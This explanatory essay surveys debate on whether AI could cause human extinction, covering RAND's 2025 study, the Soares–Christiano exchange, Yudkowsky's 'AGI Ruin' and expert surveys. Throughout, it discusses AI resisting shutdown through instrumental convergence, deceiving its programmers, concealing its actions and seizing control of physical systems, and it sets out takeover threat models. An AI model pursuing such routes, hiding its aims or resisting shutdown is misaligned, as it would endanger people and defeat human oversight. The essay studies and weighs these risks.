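In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study called "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence". Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, described its method in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by describing one. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

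A RAND team looked at nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change. Nine countries own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI fired all of them, some people would survive, because the explosions couldn't reach everyone or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's verdict that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

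Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, it would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. Vermeer thought designed pathogens could probably come close to this among the people they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the disaster, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team couldn't rule out extinction from disease or determine whether it was likely.

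Climate change caused by carbon dioxide wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and called this a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis. They wrote that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. The quantity is less than the amount of plastic people make in a year, but making it in secret would be very hard. Producing 300 million tonnes over ten years would take a hidden industry about 7 per cent the size of the world's plastics industry.

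According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without human maintainers.

Vermeer wrote that the project would fail if any of the four was missing. The last is especially demanding, because an AI that kills the people who run its power stations will soon lose its electricity. Machines would have to run the stations and hunt down the survivors. Robots may eventually make this easier. According to another RAND paper, millions of them may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

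The team concluded that it would be immensely difficult for AI to cause human extinction, but that the idea wasn't absurd. None of their scenarios could happen by accident, but Vermeer thought that someone might unintentionally build an AI with all four capabilities. If that AI then killed people, it would still be doing so deliberately.

He opposed stopping AI development as a precaution because people would give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Instead he recommended cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching for pandemics, all of which would make people safer whether or not AI became dangerous. He also supported research on AI safety.

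### What the study can show about a cleverer mind

Some of the study's findings would hold for any adversary. A superintelligence that seized every nuclear weapon would still have only about 12,000 warheads, and it couldn't heat the planet without producing the necessary greenhouse gas. The study also gives people a list of things to guard.

But it can't show that an AI would have to use one of the three routes. The Existential Risk Observatory complained that the team had tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves, and had given no reason why an AI would limit itself to those fields. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an easier route exists, and a 20 per cent chance that three researchers would find it if it did. If the researchers don't find one, that person's estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent.

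A commenter on the Observatory's article replied that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that critics should be able to name at least one better strategy. The request is reasonable, but an AI could have a better strategy even if critics can't name one. A beginner at Go can be confident of losing to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, without being able to predict its moves.

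Ricón thought such comparisons went too far. Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise millions of games, but nobody can rehearse taking over the real world. He thought modern people knew the laws of physics well enough to foresee the main steps an AI would take, such as getting money and computers, recruiting people and building robots, whereas someone in the tenth century couldn't have imagined air conditioning. He expected real surprises mainly in software. In 2021, for example, researchers found that attackers had built a working computer out of the instructions for displaying an old type of image and used it to take over phones. If he is right, RAND's list is a better guide to the physical dangers than to how an AI might gain control of physical systems.

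The Observatory's best argument was that RAND had asked how an AI could kill everyone while people could still resist, when the AI might overpower them first. It could then take centuries to kill everyone and could order people to build the robots that would replace them, which would make RAND's four requirements much easier to meet. One reader thought this changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study methods of extinction and not loss of control. But the AI would face most of the difficulties RAND found only if it tried to kill people before defeating them.

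### Why kill anyone?

Karnofsky argues in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that avoiding shutdown and controlling the world would help an AI achieve almost any aim, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence. This gives an AI a reason to defeat people, but not necessarily to kill them afterwards, since it would no longer need to do so to stop them from switching it off.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's name since 2013), tried to supply that reason in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argued that an AI completely indifferent to people could use the energy in living things for something else. It might also enclose the Sun to collect its light, and the Earth would freeze. Soares rejected the suggestion that the AI could leave people alone and mine asteroids instead, because it could mine asteroids and still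 use living things. It would keep using them as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them.

His second reason was that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. He thought killing people would be easier than watching them forever. He noted that people haven't killed all the cows, but the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the remaining horses survive largely because some people like them.

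Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human ratings, replied that Soares should have put numbers on how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that doing so would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Even slight concern for people might outweigh such a small gain.

The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. It blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius of about 6,400 kilometres. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, which is about 150 million kilometres, sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth's share is the ratio of these areas, *R*²/4*d*². An AI that collected all the rest of the Sun's output would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its usual light.

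Living things contain even less energy. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. If so, burning everything alive would yield roughly what the Sun gives off in a millisecond. A completely indifferent AI would still gain from this if collecting the energy took less than it yielded. But an AI that valued human survival even a billionth as much as everything else it could achieve would do better to leave people their sunlight and not burn living things for fuel.

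Sparing people would also slow the AI down, because the fastest industrial growth would wreck the climate. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by about a month, which he thought would barely reduce its resources in the long run. He also thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against human rivals using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter said an AI society could assign several superintelligent police officers to each human using few of its resources.

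Christiano thought an AI would quite likely care slightly about people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to avoid killing strangers they hardly care about. He saw no reason to be confident that an AI would lack such preferences about the civilisation that made it. He also suggested that people might be able to bargain for their survival. The commenter who had mentioned police officers added that an AI might spare people because it was uncertain how other powerful beings would react.

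### Would slight concern be enough?

Soares answered that giving an AI a small amount of concern for people was almost as hard as making it fully friendly. He also thought that an AI might care a little about something resembling people but not about the people who existed. It might replace them with creatures that suited its preferences better, much as humans who want to preserve nature might still alter it to stop wild animals from suffering.

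The problem of Hibbard's smiling faces arises even if an AI sets aside only a billionth of its resources for smiles, because it can make far more pictures of smiles than smiling people. Christiano's argument therefore requires an AI to care about the right thing, not just something that resembles it. Soares's argument has a similar gap, because a slight preference for people as they are would be enough to save them, and he gave only brief reasons for thinking such a preference unlikely. He said his essay was about a completely indifferent AI, and declined to argue at length about whether a real one would be indifferent.

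Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he thought three other causes were each more likely than an unopposed AI killing people for their resources. He thought the most likely was a war between AI systems. A few days' delay could lose a war, though it would hardly matter to a civilisation with billions of years ahead of it, so AIs that were fighting one another might seize what people needed to live. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people during its takeover because it had no gentler way of controlling them. Or an AI might have some particular reason to use the Earth, such as turning it into a data centre.

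On this view, people have more to fear from AIs struggling for power than from one that has overwhelming power. Soares disagreed, partly because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, leaving little time for a war. This part of the disagreement goes back to the older dispute about a hard takeoff.

Another commenter estimated that if an AI with the wrong goals took over, there was a 50 per cent chance it would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest. That makes extinction about 33 per cent likely after a takeover. He later decided that both mass death and extinction were notably less likely than this. These figures are guesses, but someone who accepts them can think a takeover probable and still not expect everyone to die.

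Christiano wrote that the exact figure made little difference to how much he worried, because a 10 per cent chance of billions of deaths would already be unacceptable. Another participant thought the figure mattered a great deal to the public, since most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He compared a warning that everyone will almost certainly die to a false claim by climate activists that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone. He admitted he hadn't thought deeply about whether some people might survive on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because he was mostly concerned with the future of the universe. But he still expected most of the possibilities to involve what he would call death.

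## The claim that few people can see the danger, 2022 to 2025

Nate Soares gave reasons to expect that an AI indifferent to people would kill everyone, but he said little about why a real AI would be indifferent. A year earlier, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had listed 43 points about why he expected general AI to kill everyone. The list contains the boldest claim of special insight in the dispute. Yudkowsky wrote that reading the list couldn't turn anyone into a core researcher on alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend. A core researcher would have to be able to "spontaneously write it from scratch", and he thought he was still the only person who could.

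The first nine points are about strategy. Yudkowsky argued that people can't escape the problem by agreeing not to build general AI or by building only weak systems, because more and more groups will be able to build a strong one. The next 27 are technical. They cover how hard it is to train an AI in safe conditions for use in dangerous ones, to give a neural network a particular goal, and to find out what it is thinking. The last seven are about the people working on the problem. Yudkowsky thought that almost all of them chose tasks on which they could appear to succeed.

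Yudkowsky now said he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. His critics often supposed that he asked for more. Ben Goertzel, for example, had understood the Singularity Institute to want a provably safe design. Yudkowsky also didn't think that building a safe superintelligence was impossible. He thought people could probably do it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

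### Only one attempt

What people lack, in his view, is the chance to fail and try again. He thought most of the danger came from this, for the following reasons:

1. Engineers can learn from a weak AI that goes wrong, because it can't kill them.
2. An AI that is able to kill everyone has to be safe the first time. If it isn't, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
3. Engineers therefore can't use trial and error on dangerous systems. They have to train good behaviour into weaker ones and hope that it lasts as the AI becomes more capable.
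4. Some problems won't show up in the weaker systems. An AI has no real option of overthrowing its operators, for example, until it is strong enough to succeed.
5. Engineers can't stop at weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one.

If each new safety method has a 10 per cent chance of working, people who can try only one will probably die. If they can try 22, they have a 90 per cent chance that at least one works. Most technology has improved through repeated attempts.

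Yudkowsky concluded from the fifth step that the first group to control a powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He said he didn't recommend this and meant it only to show how powerful the AI would need to be.

### Security mindset

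Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how to teach people to notice lethal problems on their own. He suspected the ability was related to security mindset, the habit of asking how a design could fail instead of how it is meant to work.

The term "security mindset" comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained a card to send to the company with a delivery address for the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

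Yudkowsky wrote about the idea in two fictional dialogues. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional called Coral divides the mindset into an easier part and a harder one. The easier part, ordinary paranoia, is imagining what an attacker might do and guarding against it. Many programmers can do this, which may give them a false sense of safety. The harder part is designing a system that relies on so few assumptions that it withstands attacks nobody has imagined.

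Password storage illustrates the difference. Someone with ordinary paranoia worries that thieves will steal a website's password file, and so adds stronger protections around it. A more careful designer has the website store only a scrambled version of each password, which is very hard to unscramble. When a user logs in, the website scrambles the password they enter and compares the result with the stored version. A thief who steals the file then gains much less.

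In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral admits that a clever person with ordinary paranoia might protect a very simple system by copying standard defences. The harder skill matters when a system is so new that its builders have to invent the defences themselves, as they would with general AI. Such an AI might also find the flaws in its own instructions, as Bill Hibbard's machine does when it makes pictures of smiles, so its builders would face something like an attacker even if nobody meant any harm.

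There is little evidence that the security mindset is rare. Coral argues that if a few platitudes could teach it, "the Internet would look very different". But companies also release insecure software because security costs money and customers bear much of the damage, so insecure software doesn't show that programmers can't do better. Schneier thought cryptography was easier to teach than the security mindset, though he was speculating from experience.

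Teachers have still tried to teach the security mindset. Schneier's essay describes a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno tried to teach it. In Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset*, students practice looking at the world as Schneier does and earn marks for posting one observation in each half of the term. Such courses show that teachers think practice helps, but they don't show whether it does. In 2023 Koen Schoenmakers and colleagues published interviews with 21 security professionals who said they had the mindset. Because the interviews included only people who said they had it, they can show how those people think but not how common the mindset is.

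A lot of good security has come from experience rather than foresight. PayPal's founders expected far less fraud than they got, and they built effective ways of catching it after losing millions of dollars. It is encouraging that ordinary engineers can learn this way, but PayPal could do so because it survived its first mistakes. If Yudkowsky is right that there is only one attempt with advanced AI, engineers won't have the chance to learn from theirs.

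### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano answered two weeks after the list appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, and that people might get no clear warning. He also agreed that companies could probably make valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures wouldn't force them to solve it in time.

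Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right the first time it really matters. His first objection was that Yudkowsky often slid from this to a different claim, that people can't learn anything useful from experiments beforehand. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after earlier missions had rehearsed almost everything except the landing itself.

How much people can learn beforehand greatly affects the chance that a design is safe. Suppose a design has 20 places where there could be a fatal flaw, each with a 10 per cent chance of having one. With no useful experiments, the chance that the design is safe is 12 per cent. If experiments on weaker systems reduce the risk in each place to 1 per cent, the chance rises to 82 per cent. If they reduce it in only ten places, because flaws in the others don't appear until the AI is dangerous, the chance is 32 per cent.

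Yudkowsky expected something like the last case. His example was an AI that deceives its programmers by behaving better than it otherwise would. If this problem appears at a typical point, about half of all the problems will first appear later. He thought researchers could try to produce the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the deadly ones and find solutions that still worked in a far more capable AI.

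Christiano replied that researchers could study deception before any AI was good enough at it to be dangerous. Solving it would let them go on to study the other problems, which they wouldn't live to face if they failed. This is a convincing argument for working on deception first. It doesn't guarantee that a solution found in a weak system will work in a strong one, but he expected engineers to keep training AI as it gradually improved, so that no single step would be very large.

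He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He thought AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, for example by helping with alignment research or by demonstrating the risk clearly. A company planning to seize enough power to restrict everyone else's computers would look to governments like a threat to their existence, and he thought Yudkowsky underestimated how strongly they would respond.

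### Could anyone else have written the list?

Christiano thought that other researchers hadn't written such a list mainly because they had better things to do. In his view, the list was a collection of points that people had already made, which Yudkowsky had selected according to his interests, and it served mostly to teach or persuade. Christiano therefore thought it showed what kind of writer Yudkowsky was, but was little evidence of what others could see. Christiano's organisation had already published a report on getting an AI to reveal what it knows. By his count, that report described at least ten difficulties as serious as the technical ones in the list, and about half of them weren't in Yudkowsky's list.

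That is a good answer, because Yudkowsky had treated silence as evidence of inability. He conceded that some people might have the knowledge but be unable to write it up clearly, but he didn't consider that they might not want to. One reader of Christiano's post said he had privately written out his disagreements with "AGI Ruin" when it appeared, and was pleased that many matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why he had done this privately, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree in public until Christiano did. If they were, the same fear could explain why people who agreed with parts of the list had kept quiet.

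A talented newcomer also can't pass the test, because the list is now public and nobody can prove that they would have written it unprompted. The reader who had made the private list compared the test to saying that only people who discovered climate change by themselves can help prevent it.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he had "figured this stuff out using the null string as input", meaning without anyone prompting him. This isn't true of the basic danger, which Nick Bostrom and Marvin Minsky had both pointed out to him before he accepted it. It may be truer of the technical points, but his history suggests that a person can be slow to accept the first of these problems and later become very good at noticing others.

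### What DeepMind's researchers thought

In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight members of the team had rated their agreement with each of the 43 points. Her summary lists the nine points that drew the most agreement, the four that drew the most disagreement and the 16 that divided the team most.

The team largely agreed that AI wouldn't stop at the human level, that a hostile superintelligence could easily take over, and that some problems would appear only in dangerous conditions. It also largely accepted that willingness to be corrected goes against the reasoning of a machine that pursues a goal. These beliefs include much of the basic argument, and it is alarming that people at a leading AI company hold them.

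The point about noticing lethal difficulties without being told was one of the four the team most rejected. Most of the team didn't think researchers had to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress, and one member said every existing field of research contradicted the idea. The other three points were that a pivotal act is necessary, that researchers are confusing two different approaches to alignment, and that a world which survives will already have a plan.

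The team disagreed about whether a researcher must be able to write the list. One member mostly agreed that this was necessary, but thought that reading the list could be one of several things that together produce real alignment research. Another claimed to have often written down the arguments in the list that they agreed with, and saw little use in another document. If so, Yudkowsky was not the only person who could write at least a large part of the list.

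Eight people are a small sample, and they had already chosen to work on the problem, perhaps partly because of Yudkowsky's earlier writing. Some of them judged one- or two-sentence summaries instead of the original points. They often agreed with a statement but not with how much danger it implied, and Krakovna later wished she had asked for separate scores. The poll therefore doesn't show how likely any of them thought a disaster was. More than a year later, she guessed that the pattern still held or had moved somewhat towards disagreement, but she hadn't repeated the poll.

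Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of general AI, has worked in the field since 2017. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in an interview that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI will have catastrophically wrong goals by default. But he does see the danger, since he finds the arguments strong enough to make this outcome plausible and thinks that justifies a great deal of work to prevent it.

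### An easy prediction

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It begins by separating easy predictions from hard ones. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky and Soares said they didn't know when a superintelligence would arrive or exactly how it would kill people, but they thought it was easy to predict that one built with methods like those of 2025 would do so.

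Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had written as if almost nobody else could see the difficulties. The two claims don't strictly conflict, because one is about the danger and the other is about the skill needed to find flaws in a proposed solution. Rob Bensinger of MIRI drew a similar distinction in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He had been sending people to "AGI Ruin" to explain his fears, but it was long and emphasised unsolved technical problems, so he wrote ten basic reasons instead.

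The basics make it easy to see that a superintelligence might kill everyone. But to accept the book's conclusion that it almost certainly would, no matter who built it, readers must also believe that every safety plan its builders might use would fail. Yudkowsky had called the skill of judging such plans rare, so general readers would have to rely on his judgment.

A reader can reasonably oppose building a superintelligence without examining any plan for making it safe. Similarly, someone who can't read an engineering drawing can still refuse to board the first aeroplane of a completely new type, because new machines often fail and a crash would kill everyone on board. A 10 per cent chance of a crash would be reason enough to refuse, so the passenger doesn't have to think a crash is almost certain. This general argument justifies a strong precaution, but the prediction in the title requires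 the technical argument.

The ice cube analogy makes the prediction sound more certain than it is. People know that an ice cube will melt because they have seen it happen many times and because a well-tested theory explains it. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and alignment researchers disagree about the theory behind the prediction.

### How reviewers responded

Schneier, who had popularised security mindset, recommended the book as "sober but highly readable" without endorsing the claim in its title. He said that believers and sceptics both needed to understand its arguments.

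The blogger Scott Alexander largely accepted the case for worry but was less impressed by the book's fictional account of a takeover by an AI called Sable, because he thought it relied too much on a convenient technical breakthrough. Yudkowsky and Soares offered the story only as one illustration of how things might go, so a weak plot doesn't refute them. Still, many general readers will judge the danger by whether the story seems believable.

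In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that humanity gets only a single attempt. They argue that methods which work before an AI could kill everyone may fail afterwards. Collier thought this depended on AI's abilities rising very rapidly, an assumption Yudkowsky had defended at length in earlier years but the book barely discussed. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones.

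Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book against Collier. He argued that even gradual progress must eventually produce the first AI that could win, and that its makers would still have to get it right. Harms is right that there will be a first such AI. But Collier's point bears on how much it will differ from the AI before it, and so on how likely its makers are to succeed.

The philosopher Will MacAskill was among those who criticised the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to have as many descendants as possible, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce minds with equally unintended desires. MacAskill pointed out that AI developers, unlike evolution, can choose what to train for and examine the result. Christiano had made a related objection in 2022, suggesting that breeding animals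 was a better comparison. He thought that if people carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, this would probably work within the present range of human behaviour, and might not break down until far beyond it.

Yudkowsky had answered this sort of objection in "AGI Ruin". He said that evolution was the only known case of a training process producing general intelligence, and that it was suspicious to ignore it in favour of cases that produced none. That makes evolution a fair warning, but one case can't show how often the same thing would happen under a different process, particularly one whose designers know about the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also published long answers to common objections on the book's website.

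The book's remedy is an international agreement to stop building more powerful AI. Some readers saw this as a reversal, because Yudkowsky had written in "AGI Ruin" that people can't just decide not to build general AI. But he had made an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and AI software. He seems to have become more willing to argue for such a halt, perhaps because he had given up on the technical alternative.

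### Yudkowsky's record of prediction

A reader who can't judge the technical arguments may want to know how often Yudkowsky has been right. He deserves credit for taking the danger seriously long before most AI researchers did. He was also right that an AI could predict the shapes of proteins, as AlphaFold later did. Critics had said this might take a computer the size of a planet.

His failures include a bet against the existence of the Higgs boson, which physicists found in 2012. He also expected general AI to come from a small group, not a large industry. The second mistake matters more here because a small group that suddenly overtakes everyone is much harder to watch and correct than several large companies improving their products in public.

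Christiano thought that if twenty years of events had really supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, they should help him predict the next few years better than people who don't share them. He offered to compare forecasts on any questions Yudkowsky chose. They had already compared forecasts on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 per cent, and Christiano put it below 8 per cent. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had reached that standard.

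Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but by less than it sounds, because he also thought the result was unlikely. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on the speed of progress in mathematics. That has some bearing on how soon AI will become dangerous, but almost none on whether it will have the wrong goals.

In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc, who isn't an alignment researcher, reassessed the whole list. He agreed with most of it but found that events had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. In 2022 Christiano had predicted that companies would train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and combine the resulting skills in large projects. He also expected AI to become useful in research before it became catastrophically dangerous. When lc wrote this in April 2026, AI companies worked much as Christiano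 had described, and the sharp rise in capability that Yudkowsky considered likely hadn't happened.

Lc was harsher about one of Yudkowsky's technical points, that an AI trained to solve the problems people want solved will readily solve others too. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Lc noted that companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and that those skills improve much faster than the rest. A commenter replied that when companies train models to be good software engineers, the models also become good lawyers. Both were judging how far skills spread without the companies' internal measurements.

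His main complaint was that phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" protected the list from being proved wrong. If an AI hasn't behaved as Yudkowsky predicted, one can always say that it isn't powerful enough yet. Yudkowsky's usual defence is that a person may know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. This can be true, as with the ice cube. But lc pointed out that some people who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the landing had predicted the path fairly well.

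Several commenters thought lc was too generous to the other side. One reported that Christiano himself now gave only a 40 per cent chance to the slow takeoff he had once expected, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Another argued that danger might not rise smoothly even if capability did. It might stay near zero through many small improvements and then climb steeply once an AI became able to deceive its makers and escape. If so, people could have learned very little about the later improvements from the harmless early ones, though Yudkowsky would also have gained no new evidence from them that he was right.

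## What surveys show about who is worried

If seeing the danger takes special insight, worry about AI should rise with some measurable trait, such as expertise in AI, forecasting skill or knowledge of the arguments. People have collected data on this since 2011.

Alexander Kruel was one of the first people to survey experts about the risks of AI. In 2010 he asked on LessWrong why so few experts were alarmed, and he then began writing to the experts themselves. He interviewed 37 people in AI and related fields, according to AI Impacts' summary, *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). Among those who gave full figures, the median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2025 and a 50 per cent chance by 2035. Most respondents seem to have found it implausible that such an AI would cause human extinction. They expected human-level AI within a few decades, so their lack of alarm wasn't because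 they thought it was far off.

Kruel's wording may have put some of them off. *Interview Series On Risks From AI* records that he asked how likely extinction was within 100 years if somebody built a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe. One interviewee, Uther, expected problems "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'", and thought these less worrying because the AI wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. A reader of *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* liked the comparison but thought Uther hadn't considered how badly such an AI could go wrong. Norbert Wiener had used the same fable as a warning. Uther understood how the accident would happen but disagreed about how bad it would be.

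### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

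The newest edition of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers came out in September 2026, although the researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because some people gave much higher figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

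So the thought is common among AI researchers, not limited to a small circle, but it isn't their main worry. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the next thirty years, 83 per cent felt substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) as their main concern when answering in their own words.

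These results can all be true, because a person may give a disaster a 10 per cent chance and still think more often about a more likely problem. But 10 per cent is a very high chance of losing everything, so some respondents may not take their own figure very seriously. Respondents also disagreed about which pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing a faster one and 34 per cent a slower one.

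### Knowing the arguments

A researcher can be an expert on AI without having studied the case for danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at whether this explains which experts worry. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered.

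About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and 63 per cent said the same of instrumental convergence. The paper's figures show that 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but its summary gives this as the share who had heard of it at all.

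People who knew AI safety concepts tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the overall relationship was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

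A handful of people could have produced much of that correlation. All nine averages that Field gives for AI safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. These seven hardly ever thought the risks were overstated. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and the standard deviation on that scale was 1.3 points, the correlation would be about −0.16 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

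The correlation that Field found also doesn't show what causes what, because any of three processes would produce it. Learning the arguments may make people worry. People who already worry are more likely to read about the subject, and those who find the arguments silly soon stop reading. Friends or colleagues may also introduce someone to both the vocabulary and the worry.

Field tried to separate these explanations with an experiment. Participants read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The warnings had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need the danger explained to them. The texts took under five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 for each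 text. With groups that small, comparing final answers would reliably detect only differences of at least about one point on a five-point scale.

Most participants in Field's survey didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Agreement averaged 3.7 out of 5 among safety researchers and about 3.4 among academics and industry researchers. The groups differed much more on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, with averages of 1.3 among safety researchers, 2.7 among industry researchers and 2.9 among academics. Many researchers accept Russell's argument about the coffee robot without knowing the term for it, but think the off switch would still work.

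### Forecasters against specialists

Expertise in AI isn't the same as skill at prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament to compare skilled forecasters with subject experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

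Experts and superforecasters could win money for accurate forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, their different strengths were supposed to bring them to agreement. The two groups still disagreed about the risk from AI. Longterm Wiki puts the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, about an eightfold difference.

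One possible explanation was that the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of this explanation in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 11 worried specialists and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

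Neither group changed its estimate much. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said that even these changes weren't due to the arguments.

This is the best evidence in any of the surveys that an intelligent person can study the argument carefully and remain unconvinced. The institute had deliberately chosen people who disagreed strongly, however, and it found the worried ones through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. Such people may be harder to move than most. The two groups also agreed about more than their headline figures suggest:

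- Both thought that AI better than people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields would probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics' median was 90 per cent and the worried group's 88 per cent.
- Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.
- The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The sceptics expected this in 2450.

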